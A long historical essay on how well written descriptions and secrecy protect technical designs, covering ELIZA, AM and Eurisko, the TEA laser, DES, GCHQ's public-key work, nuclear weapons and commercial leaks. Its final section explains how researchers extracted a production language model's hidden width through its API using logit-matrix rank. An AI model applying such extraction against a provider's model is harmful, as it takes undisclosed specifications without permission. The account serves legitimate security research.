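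Weizenbaum's article described ELIZA's main mechanism accurately but left out nearly all of its teaching mode. Typing a plus sign in the recovered program starts this mode, in which the user can add rules, replace them, change their ranks and save the result. Weizenbaum named the program after its ability to be taught, because the Eliza of the play *Pygmalion* learns to seem more civilised. Yet he mentioned this ability only briefly in the article and, as far as the restorers know, described it nowhere else, so nobody could have reproduced the commands from the article. Running the code also showed that the program crashes if the user types a number, as in "you are 999 today", a bug the restorers thought would have been very hard to find just by reading the code.

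Many people also misunderstood what ELIZA was for. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum intended it as a platform for research into conversations between people and machines, not as a chatbot. The title of his article described this research purpose. People who saw only copies of the program could study its behaviour, and often its code, without learning about that purpose.

ELIZA is close to the best case for learning a program's design from a written description. Weizenbaum wanted readers to understand it, the mechanism was simple, and a reader who knew the notation could work out any reply by hand from the printed script. An outsider can expect to learn much less from a description of a program whose interesting behaviour comes from hundreds of interacting rules.

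### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM as an experiment in automatic discovery for his doctoral thesis at Stanford University, finished in 1976. He supplied basic concepts from set theory, such as lists, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for forming new concepts and choosing which to explore. From these, AM produced concepts that corresponded to whole numbers, addition and prime numbers. It also generated Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

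AM's step from lists to numbers shows how the program worked. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains that Lenat gave AM a test for whether two lists are equal, and AM generalised it into a test for whether they are the same size. A test for equality can go along both lists, compare the items in each position and check that the lists end together. AM might have generalised such a test by deleting the comparison of items, which would leave only the check that the lists are equally long.

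A heuristic called CANONIZE then took both tests and constructed a function *f* that connects them. If *p*₁ is the test for equal size and *p*₂ the test for equality, the function has to satisfy

*p*₁(*x*, *y*) is true exactly when *p*₂(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) is true

The function that AM constructed replaces every item in a list with the symbol T, so lists of the same size become equal. For example, (apple, pear, plum) and (7, 7, 2) both become (T, T, T). A list of three Ts can therefore stand for the number 3, and joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives five Ts, which amounts to adding 2 and 3.

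Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM as a case study of how AI researchers report their work. They complained that much of the field consisted of impressive programs whose theoretical content was not always clear, which gave other researchers no stable base to build on. They called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". When they examined Lenat's account closely, they found headings that did not match the rules under them, and had to guess where the program stored some of its rules and how it combined others.

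Lenat drafted a response in 1982, before the criticism appeared in print. He admitted to some sloppiness and agreed with the general moral, though he wished his critics had chosen someone else's program. He argued that his account could not have been too sloppy, because Ritchie and Hanna had guessed a whole series of details about how AM stored its rules exactly right. On other points he thought they had misunderstood him. The 243 rules in the thesis corresponded to only about 150 in the program, because he had sometimes coded several rules that worked together as one large block. He maintained that he had described the program's overall control correctly, but conceded that he had not described the rules in enough detail, since he had condensed them and put them into English for the thesis.

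Lenat had a point about the guesses, since Ritchie and Hanna, two experts who had not written the program, filled the gaps in its description correctly. But they could be sure of their guesses only after Lenat had confirmed them, and a rival could not ask him. If a description has ten gaps, each with two plausible ways to fill it, a rival who can check each gap separately needs at most ten tests. If a wrong guess shows up only as a failure of the whole program to discover anything interesting, the rival may have to try up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

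Filling the gaps would still not have explained why AM worked. In his thesis, Lenat suggested that the program's power came from its heuristics, and that it eventually ran out of discoveries because it could not invent new heuristics. He built its successor, Eurisko, to invent them, which turned out to be much harder than he had expected. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, printed directly after Ritchie and Hanna's article, Lenat and Brown wrote that the work on Eurisko had made it clearer why AM had succeeded, and they gave a crucial role to the way AM represented concepts. AM wrote its concepts as short Lisp programs. Mathematical ideas happen to be very concise in Lisp, so a small change to one of these programs often produces another meaningful idea, as when a test for equality turns into a test for size. In other subjects, Lenat had to engineer a representation with this property.

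So someone who understood every page of the thesis in 1976 would have missed what Lenat later considered crucial. He could not have disclosed it then, because he had not yet worked it out. This supports the claim that descriptions may fail to convey insight, but it doesn't support relying on secrecy to protect a project, since there was no insight yet to keep secret. An outsider who rebuilt the program might even have found the explanation before Lenat did.

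Haase tried to rebuild AM. He wrote that he had implemented a prototype of his own discovery program, Cyrano, "almost directly from Lenat's description of AM and Eurisko". He called this work a partial reimplementation, so it shows that a reader in the same field could get a long way, but not that anyone could have recovered the whole of AM. He also found that CANONIZE was more limited than Lenat's description of it. Lenat described it as accepting any two suitable tests, but in practice it could recognise only a few simple differences between tests on lists, such as whether they ignored the order of the items. AM used it just once, to get from lists to numbers.

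Eurisko was harder to assess from outside. Lenat (1983) reported results in eight areas, including the design of three-dimensional computer chips and of naval fleets. In 1981 Eurisko won a national tournament of the space-combat game Traveller with a fleet that followed principles it had discovered, as the writer George Johnson put it, "with some help from its inventor". A rival could not tell from a list of victories how much Lenat had helped. In the online thread *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, someone who had looked for later work based on the program was baffled to find almost none, and also found nobody arguing that it was a dead end. The lack of successors might mean that the papers were too vague to build on, or that few researchers tried.

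Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself and later said he had no copies of AM or Eurisko. But in November 2023 a programmer who writes as White_Flame searched for file names that Lenat had printed in his thesis and found the code in a public archive of old Stanford files. An update to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023) reports that another enthusiast had got Eurisko running "with almost no changes". This shows that the code was real and reasonably complete, but settling Ritchie and Hanna's complaint would require someone to compare the code with the thesis rule by rule. They would also need the right version, since one of AM's main files in the archive is much newer than the others.

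### What a suggestive name can hide

In the year Lenat finished his thesis, the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a more general way that accounts of AI programs mislead. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he objected to programmers giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, most of all the researcher (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He suggested calling the loop something like G0034 instead, and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands.

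*Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples. Some programs represented the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking an item called HAPPINESS to an item called STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 doesn't change what the computer can do. But the statement that happiness is a G1073 looks much less impressive, because the reader was supplying the meaning of the old name.

The same test works on written descriptions. If someone changes DREAMT to G12 throughout ELIZA's script, a reader can still say exactly what the program will do with a sentence containing G12, because the rule doesn't depend on what the word means. One of AM's heuristics applies when the inputs to an operation include an interesting special case, and it defines a new version of the operation for that case alone. This is how AM came to add only prime numbers and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture. If "interesting"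 is changed to G0034, a rival can't build anything from the heuristic without the procedure that decides which cases are G0034, and much of the program's success may depend on that procedure.

Haase made a similar point about AM's best-known discovery. The program produced a class of lists called BAGS-OF-Ts, and Lenat named the class "Numbers". Anyone who reads that AM discovered numbers will probably credit it with much of what people know about numbers. The name is fair in one way, because AM's lists of Ts do add up correctly. But readers can't tell from the name that AM's method could not be used again on its own results, for example to get from whole numbers to fractions.

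Haase admitted that his own work was open to McDermott's criticism, since he also used words like "concept" and "abstraction" loosely. He defended them as descriptions of the task, and said he did not believe his program's concepts were concepts in the fullest sense. Such words are a reasonable way to tell colleagues what a program is for, but someone trying to rebuild it may not be able to tell from the text which words refer to an existing procedure and which describe what the programmer hoped to achieve. A laboratory can therefore keep much of its design private without intending to, by writing about it in the ordinary way.

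### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

McDermott's researchers had the code, so they could have written down what their programs did. The sociologist Harry Collins studied people who could not have written everything down, because they did not know all of it themselves. In the late 1960s many laboratories wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power. These lasers need a uniform electric discharge, but at high pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. The device, which became known as the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, worked in 1968, but the laboratory kept it secret until 1970.

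Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and later visited five laboratories in North America. The laser was neither large nor expensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one.

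In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021), Collins described one detail that the articles did not convey. The circuit diagram showed a wire between a large capacitor, which stores electric charge, and the top electrode. A builder working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and so needed a long wire to reach the electrode. Long wires have more inductance, so they resist sudden changes in current, and the laser depended on very short pulses. The result looked like a laser but produced no beam. Builders who had visited a working laser copied the complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, which they could do without knowing what it was for.

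The need for a short wire was tacit knowledge. The laser's developers knew less about the device than their articles might suggest. One scientist told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Another laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. One group found this impossible, and Collins estimated that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000. A second group filed the electrodes roughly into shape and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly well.

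Second-hand instruction did not help either. Twice, people told Collins they had tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details of the laser but had never built one. Another group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out why the copy didn't work, and gave up.

But scientists also left some information out of their articles on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what you publish is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for others to do it too. Scientists often answered every question from visitors truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. The failures Collins recorded therefore had two causes, deliberate withholding and tacit knowledge, and his interviews don't show how much each contributed. An AI company can decide how much to withhold, but tacit knowledge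 protects it whether or not it wants that, and can slow down its new employees as well as its rivals.

Collins was careful not to overstate his findings. He chose a new experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and he did not claim that building the laser from published sources was impossible. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that decided to work from it still began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements.

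Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, described a case in which missing know-how mattered for much longer. Western scientists had only just managed to repeat Russian measurements, made twenty years earlier, of how long a sapphire crystal goes on vibrating. Collins thought that gaps in tacit knowledge were partly responsible for the delay. Other causes, such as a lack of trust in the original results, may also have contributed.

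A programmer who has a program's code can copy it perfectly, whereas a laser may not work if a wire is the wrong length. But someone who has only a description of the program must write new code and, for a neural network, choose settings for training it. Researchers often find good settings by trial and error, as the laser builders did, and may be unable to explain why the settings work.

### Rebuilding from modern papers

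The laser study covers a dozen laboratories and one device. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, recorded the features of each paper, and used statistics to look for what makes a paper reproducible. He did not look at any code the researchers had released, because it might have influenced how he read the paper.

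Raff was right to work without the released code. Running that code tests whether it works, but not whether the paper describes it adequately. A program may contain an important step that its author forgot to mention, and anyone who downloads the program will get that step too. Raff put himself in the position of a competitor who has only the description. But he was only one reader, and a specialist in a paper's subject might have succeeded where he failed.

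More recently, researchers have given the same job to AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software. *PaperBench* (2025) tests how well they can replicate AI research from scratch. Each paper has a rubric that divides the work into parts and the parts into smaller requirements, which graders mark as met or not met. The score is the share of requirements the agent met, with some counting more than others.

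Such a score measures how much of the work an agent has reproduced, not how much of the idea it has understood. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 3 to a paper's method, 1 to preparing the data and 1 to the evaluation. The method has two equally weighted requirements, a standard training procedure and a new formula that is the paper's main contribution. An agent that gets everything right except the formula scores (3 × ½ + 1 + 1)/5, or 70 per cent, for work that any competent engineer could have done without the paper. An agent can also get the formula right but score poorly because it fails at most of the routine work.

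The rubrics also depended on information from outside the papers. The PaperBench team had the researchers who wrote each paper check its rubric, and thanked them for clarifying their methods and sharing additional materials, which it called invaluable. The team had read the finished papers carefully and still found it useful to ask, as the American laser builders did.

*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a version of the test in which a language model judges whether the code looks correct without anyone running it. This saves a lot of computing, but it would miss code that looks correct and does not work. The same study stopped its agents after an hour, because the *PaperBench* results showed that two standard agents improved little after that. The papers may have lacked information that further work could not supply, but it is at least as likely that the agents of early 2025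 were bad at finding and correcting their own mistakes over a longer period. A human replicator who gets stuck can run a small experiment to choose between two readings of a sentence, and an agent that learns to do this well will need less information from the paper.

### What the reader already knows

How much a description conveys depends on what its readers already know as well as on what its author wrote. When Lane and colleagues restored ELIZA, they found that a routine called LETTER was missing from both the archive and the manuals. They inferred from the way the rest of the program used it that it sorted characters into 14 classes, with digits in one and commas in another, and wrote a replacement. They had the surrounding code, and one of them had worked with Weizenbaum's programming tools for years. Ritchie and Hanna guessed AM's missing details in much the same way. Collins tells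 of a scientist at the Canadian laboratory who looked at someone else's laser and saw that it depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people then thought unimportant. He recognised this only because of his earlier experience.

AI laboratories that train similar neural networks share much of this background. If one publishes half a page about an improvement to a standard method, the others can probably fill in most of the rest. They will have a harder time with a new paradigm, because they have had no chance to learn the know-how it requires. The claim about secret designs is therefore strongest for the kind of advance that interested Yudkowsky, and weaker for the improvements laboratories usually make.

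Nearly all the evidence here also comes from people who meant, at least in part, to inform their readers. A company announcing a product, as OpenAI did with o1, can leave out far more. Even a complete specification may omit the reasons for a design, as when a well-known cipher's designers published every step but kept their reasoning secret.

Understanding an idea can take much less information than building a device that uses it. The first version of the TEA laser was simple, at least in retrospect, though experts had said beforehand that its principle could not work. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more complicated second version, yet the simpler design seems not to have occurred to them. Most British scientists learned from a short note in *New Scientist* that the laser existed, and therefore that one could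 be built, but they still had to telephone and travel before they could make one work.

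## How long has secrecy protected technical ideas in other fields?

The Canadian laboratory kept its TEA laser secret for about two years. Other organisations have kept technical ideas secret for decades, but their lead over rivals may have been shorter, because rivals sometimes found the same ideas independently.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s, a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. The US government adopted IBM's cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and published the whole algorithm, but the reasons for its design stayed secret for seventeen years. Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the team kept them secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which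 makes and breaks codes for the US government, because they would have revealed a method of attack that worked against many other ciphers.

DES takes 64 bits of a message, splits them into two halves and scrambles them in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit secret key. Each round mixes one half with some bits of the key, looks up the result in eight substitution tables (S-boxes), and uses the output to change the other half. Each table has 64 entries, one for every pattern of six bits, and each entry is a pattern of four bits. Without the tables, DES would be linear, so an attacker could write it as a set of simple equations and solve them for the key. Anyone who read the standard could see that the tables mattered, but not why IBM had chosen those particular numbers.

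The reason involves the difference between two messages. DES mixes in the key using exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Suppose four bits of one message are 1011 and the matching bits of another are 0110. They differ in the first, second and fourth places, so XOR gives 1101. Mixing both with the key bits 0101 gives 1110 and 0011, which still differ by 1101. Any other key would also leave the difference unchanged, because it flips the same bits in both messages. An attacker who can get a machine to encrypt chosen pairs of messages can therefore know the difference that enters a table without knowing the key.

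The difference that comes out is less certain, but an attacker can bet on it. For example, 32 pairs of inputs have the difference 110100, and in one of the tables eight of those pairs give outputs that differ by 0010. A bet on 0010 will be right a quarter of the time. The attack, called differential cryptanalysis, needs a chain of such bets to succeed from one round to the next. IBM's designers chose tables in which no bet is better than one in four, and made small differences spread so that an attacker would have to win many bets. The most promising chain involves three neighbouring tables in every second round. The three bets succeed together with a probability of

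(7/32) × (4/32) × (5/32) = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234

This has to happen in six rounds, so the chain succeeds about once in 234⁶ (1.6 × 10¹⁴) attempts. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who later published the attack on DES, estimated that the attack would need about that many chosen messages. No attacker could realistically get a bank's machine to encrypt so many.

A reader could have counted the pairs with a pencil in 1977, but only someone who already had the attack in mind would have had a reason to. In 1976 Martin Hellman, Whitfield Diffie and five others reported that they had discovered several of IBM's rules for the tables by reverse engineering the proposed standard. One rule on Coppersmith's list is that changing a single input bit must change at least two output bits. Anyone can check that the tables obey this rule, but it looks like ordinary good practice in a cipher, which is supposed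 to scramble things. Outsiders could therefore recover part of the specification without learning the reason for it. Many people also noticed that IBM was holding something back and suspected a trap door, or hidden weakness, though IBM was actually concealing a strength in the design.

The IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. Biham and Shamir began investigating it in 1988, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, after it had been secret for about sixteen years, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. According to the encyclopaedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, the tables in DES resisted the attack much better than random ones would have, which strongly suggested that IBM had known about it. The tables had been in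 print since the 1970s, but nobody could recognise this evidence in them without knowing the technique.

This is the strongest case for the claim about secret designs. Outsiders had the full algorithm and could run it themselves, but they did not find the reason for its tables by studying them. A bank could use DES safely without knowing that reason, but the designer of a new cipher needed it to know what to guard against. The Japanese company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, and in 1988 Bert den Boer broke a four-round version using some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis. Murphy then used the full method against FEAL.

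The secret may have lasted sixteen years partly because few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s. The IBM team also missed another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui later developed. It needs less text and works with any messages the attacker happens to know. One of IBM's rules helped against it, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had not used a stronger rule that would have helped more.

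### Public-key cryptography

People who wondered about DES could at least study its tables. The British intelligence agency GCHQ published nothing about its own discovery in cryptography, so outsiders had nothing to reverse engineer.

In the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage the huge quantities of secret keys they needed. James Ellis worked for the part of GCHQ that provided the government's codes. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone thought it obvious that two people could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret, so nobody had any incentive to look for a way. He changed his mind when he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line to drown out the speech, and then subtract it, which only the receiver could do. In January 1970 Ellis proved that encrypted messages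 could work on a similar principle, though his proof relied on impossibly large tables.

His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. Cocks (1973), *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, describes it in about a page, and small numbers are enough to show how it works. The receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 5, and announces their product, 15. To send the number 7, the sender raises it to the fifteenth power, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, 13. Knowing the two primes, the receiver can work out that the message leaves the same remainder as 13³ when divided by 5, and the same remainder as 13 when divided by 3. Those remainders are 2 and 1, and the only number below 15 that fits both is 7. An eavesdropper can easily split 15 into 3 and 5, but would have no practical way to split the product of two primes that are hundreds of digits long.

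Two months later, Williamson (1974) proposed another method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*. He then thought of a simpler one, in which two people exchange numbers openly and both end up with the same secret key. Ellis describes it as the sort of idea that is "obvious once some-one else has thought of it", and gives the dates on which academics published the same ideas.

| Idea | Written up at GCHQ | Published by academics | Gap |
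|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption is possible without a shared secret | January 1970 | June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 6 years 5 months |
| A method that relies on the difficulty of finding prime factors | November 1973 | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key in the open | August 1976 | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 3 months |

GCHQ's lead was longer than the last gap suggests, because Malcolm Williamson had the idea well before he wrote it up. GCHQ kept the work secret until December 1997. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* states that Diffie and Hellman did not know about it, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to parallel invention. Cocks's method stayed secret for 24 years, but GCHQ was ahead for less than three and a half of them.

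GCHQ may not have gained much from those years. Schneier (1998) argued in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that it had discovered the mathematics without understanding its significance. The people who later rediscovered the idea came to understand it better. An army can distribute keys down its chain of command and rarely needs to talk securely to strangers, whereas businesses and private individuals constantly need to. The British did not think of digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message, and according to Schneier the first military device to use public-key cryptography did not appear until the 1980s.

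Ellis's colleagues knew from his proof that a practical method might exist, and they took nearly four years to find one. Diffie and Hellman raised the possibility in public, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had a method ten months later. One comparison doesn't prove much, but publishing a question allows many more people to work on it.

Famous cases like these may make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Historians know about GCHQ's discovery because GCHQ disclosed it, and they know that others rediscovered it because those people published. An idea that an organisation has never disclosed and nobody else has found won't appear in any history.

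### Nuclear weapons

Cocks's idea was usable almost as soon as he had it. An atomic bomb requires rare materials and a lot of machinery, so a country can know the idea and still be years away from building one.

On 11 August 1945, five days after bombing Hiroshima, the United States released the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project. It described the "gun" design, which fires one piece of uranium into another to start a chain reaction. It left out implosion, the design of the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the advanced technical details were what needed protection, while his critics thought that even a general outline would save a rival time. The study quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who considered the critics more right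 than wrong. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of new workers.

Spies supplied much of what the report omitted. Because two of them passed on the implosion design, Soviet scientists had some assurance that it was not American disinformation. According to the study, spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years anyway.

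The Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, ran the Nth Country Experiment to learn what people could do without spies. It recruited three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew little about such weapons, and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified information alone. They succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read a lot of published physics. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about a design does little to stop people with both advantages, though it does not show that the three could have built their bomb.

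In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that building nuclear weapons depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly "uninvent" them if designers stopped passing on their skills. A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* presents the evidence at length. By early 1943 American physicists had essentially the whole idea of the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had thought that three experienced theorists and about three younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. The physicists had expected to buy a gun from the army or navy, for example, but had to design their own because no existing gun was both fast enough and small enough to carry in a bomber.

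Later programmes had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work, and some had much more than that. MacKenzie and Spinardi give these dates:

| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | First thermonuclear test | Design information from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 (3 years) | 1952 (7 more) | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 (4 years) | 1953 (4 more) | Documents from spies |
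| Britain | 1947 | 1952 (5 years) | 1957 (5 more) | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 (5 years) | 1968 (8 more) | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 (9 years) | 1967 (3 more) | Shredded but legible Soviet papers |

The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb, and each took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that his scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments despite the stolen documents. The British could not stop their explosive blocks from shrinking unevenly in the moulds, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

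But these programmes also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes years however much a country knows about bomb design. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the dates therefore don't show how long the design work alone would have taken. Livermore's first two bombs failed in 1953, even though it could use American uranium and the documents from Los Alamos. That isn't a clear test either, because Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of design. The evidence from Pakistan is more direct, but second-hand. US officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that worked, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master implosion.

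Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a weapons programme but probably won't stop it. He took much of his history from MacKenzie and Spinardi, so his agreement with them is not independent support. But he added a useful example from biology. When the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. Tacit knowledge may therefore protect a leader for some years, until anyone can buy a substitute for it.

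The hydrogen bomb depended more on a single insight. In early 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller proposed using an atomic explosion to compress the fusion fuel as well as heat it. The US government has never officially disclosed exactly how the arrangement works, but MacKenzie and Spinardi write that all modern hydrogen bombs appear to use it or an equivalent that others developed independently. Three of the four countries that followed the United States went from an atomic to a thermonuclear explosion faster than it had, though those first tests may not all have used the same arrangement. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland worked out parts of the arrangement for an American magazine. The government went to court to stop him, which effectively confirmed some of his conclusions.

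The nuclear cases therefore support the claim less than the long delays suggest. Copying a bomb was slow mainly because the engineering was hard, and rivals who could do the engineering found or reconstructed the ideas themselves.

### Commercial secrets

GCHQ and the American bomb project could threaten people who talked with prison. Companies have less power over their staff, and they have to sell their products. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly information reached their rivals. On average, rivals knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something new. They generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year. If a product took two years to develop, rivals would usually have known about the project before it was finished.

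The one-year figure covers both products and processes, but there is good reason to expect processes to stay secret longer. A rival can buy a new plastic and analyse it, but the analysis may reveal little about the temperatures and steps used to make it. To learn those, the rival needs someone who has seen the factory. In AI, the finished model is the product and the training method is the process, so the ideas that matter most may well take longer than Mansfield's average to reach rivals.

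The figure also doesn't measure reverse engineering alone. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) pointed out that engineers usually can't find the specialised know-how they need in publications. They have to develop it themselves or ask other specialists, and those most likely to know often work for competitors. Rivals who learned within a year how a process worked may have found out by asking another company's engineers.

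*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how ideas spread, and found a typical lag between firms of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's partly because they include the time a firm takes to use an idea after learning of it. An engineer can hear about a competitor's method over lunch, but the company may need several more years to produce work that builds on it.

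### Which conditions apply to AI?

How long an AI laboratory's secret lasts depends partly on how hard it is for a rival to test a guess. Cryptographers can check a proposed method on paper, whereas bomb designers need plutonium and a test site. AI is somewhere in between. Training a small neural network is cheap, so rivals can try many ideas. But if an idea pays off only in very large systems, they have to commit a lot of hardware before they know whether they have guessed correctly, so even an idea that can be described in a few sentences could stay exclusive for some time. Announcing a success, even without revealing the method, makes that commitment easier for rivals to justify, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for the Soviet Union.

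A leader's monopoly on an idea also tends to be shorter when it has more rivals. Suppose each rival has a 5 per cent chance per year of finding the idea independently. A single rival then has an even chance of finding it within about thirteen and a half years. With ten rivals, there is an even chance that at least one will find it within about sixteen months. If that rival publishes, as Diffie and Hellman did, everyone has the idea. If it keeps quiet, each of the other nine must still find the idea independently, which takes twenty years on average. So when laboratories are secretive, the leader can lose its monopoly quickly while most of its rivals still lack the idea.

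This calculation assumes that the rivals search independently, but people with the same training tend to look in the same places. Everyone around Ellis believed that encryption without a shared secret was impossible, so ten more colleagues with the same belief would not have helped. When an idea is only a small step beyond common knowledge, shared training instead makes several groups likely to try it at about the same time. The physics of the bomb was such a step, and British, French and Soviet scientists all considered the possibility during the war. Improvements to standard neural networks are probably similar, but a new paradigm might be more like Ellis's idea.

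*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that AI researchers rely on "taste", a largely tacit sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Taste would be hard to steal, so the more the leading laboratory owes its lead to taste, the less spies can help its rivals. The paper leaves open whether the best researchers at the leading laboratory have better taste than those at its closest rival. It also argues that stealing abstract ideas about algorithms would matter less if existing methods could produce very advanced AI just by using much larger neural networks, because the leader would then have fewer such ideas worth taking.

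Finally, AI companies usually need customers, whereas GCHQ had none and could keep its discovery entirely to itself. IBM's algorithm had to be public to serve as a standard, and Mansfield's firms sold products that a rival could buy and take apart. A company that sells access to a model over the internet reveals less than any of those firms did, because the model stays on the company's own computers and rivals see only what the interface returns.

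## What can be measured about a commercial AI model through its interface?

Companies usually sell access to a language model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text and receive the model's reply. Some APIs also return a few of the scores the model used to choose its words, and any customer can time the reply. Researchers have used the text, the scores and the timing to estimate specifications that the companies don't disclose. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the architecture, the model's size, the hardware and the training method.

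### From a hidden vector to a list of scores

A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, before it picks the next token. The length of this list is the model's width, *h*. The model also stores a list of *h* numbers for every token in its vocabulary. It computes a token's score, or logit, by multiplying the hidden vector and the token's list number by number and adding up the products. In a model of width 2, the hidden vector (3, −1) and the list (2, 1) for "cat" would give "cat" a logit of 3 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 5. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

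A narrow model can produce only some combinations of logits. Suppose the same model stores (1, −1) for "dog" and (3, 0) for "fox". The list for "fox" is the sum of the lists for "cat" and "dog", so its logit is always the sum of theirs, whatever the text. Here the logits are 5, 4 and 9. Because the model's width is 2, every other token's list is also a weighted sum of the lists for "cat" and "dog", and anyone who knew the weights could calculate that token's logit from the logits for "cat" and "dog".

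The same thing happens in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 2,048. Each prompt produces 50,000 logits, but the model calculates them all from 2,048 numbers. An investigator who sends *n* prompts can write the logits for each one as a column of a matrix *Q*, which has 50,000 rows. Then

*Q* = *W* × *H*

where *W* (50,000 × 2,048) contains the stored lists and *H* (2,048 × *n*) contains the hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns of which none is a combination of the others. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of the matrices that went into it, and neither *W* nor *H* can have a rank above 2,048, so *Q* can't either. After 1,000 prompts the rank of *Q* will normally be 1,000, because each prompt adds something new. After 2,048 prompts it will be 2,048. From then on every new column is a combination of earlier ones, and the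 rank is still 2,048 after 30,000 prompts. An investigator who sees the rank stop growing has measured the width.

Computers round their numbers, so no column is ever an exact combination of the others. The investigator instead calculates the singular values of *Q*, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sudden drop. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and came within one of the true width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they measured a width of 757 instead of 768, because at the precision at which it normally runs, the model uses only 757 of the 768 directions its designers gave it.

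### The measurements of 2024

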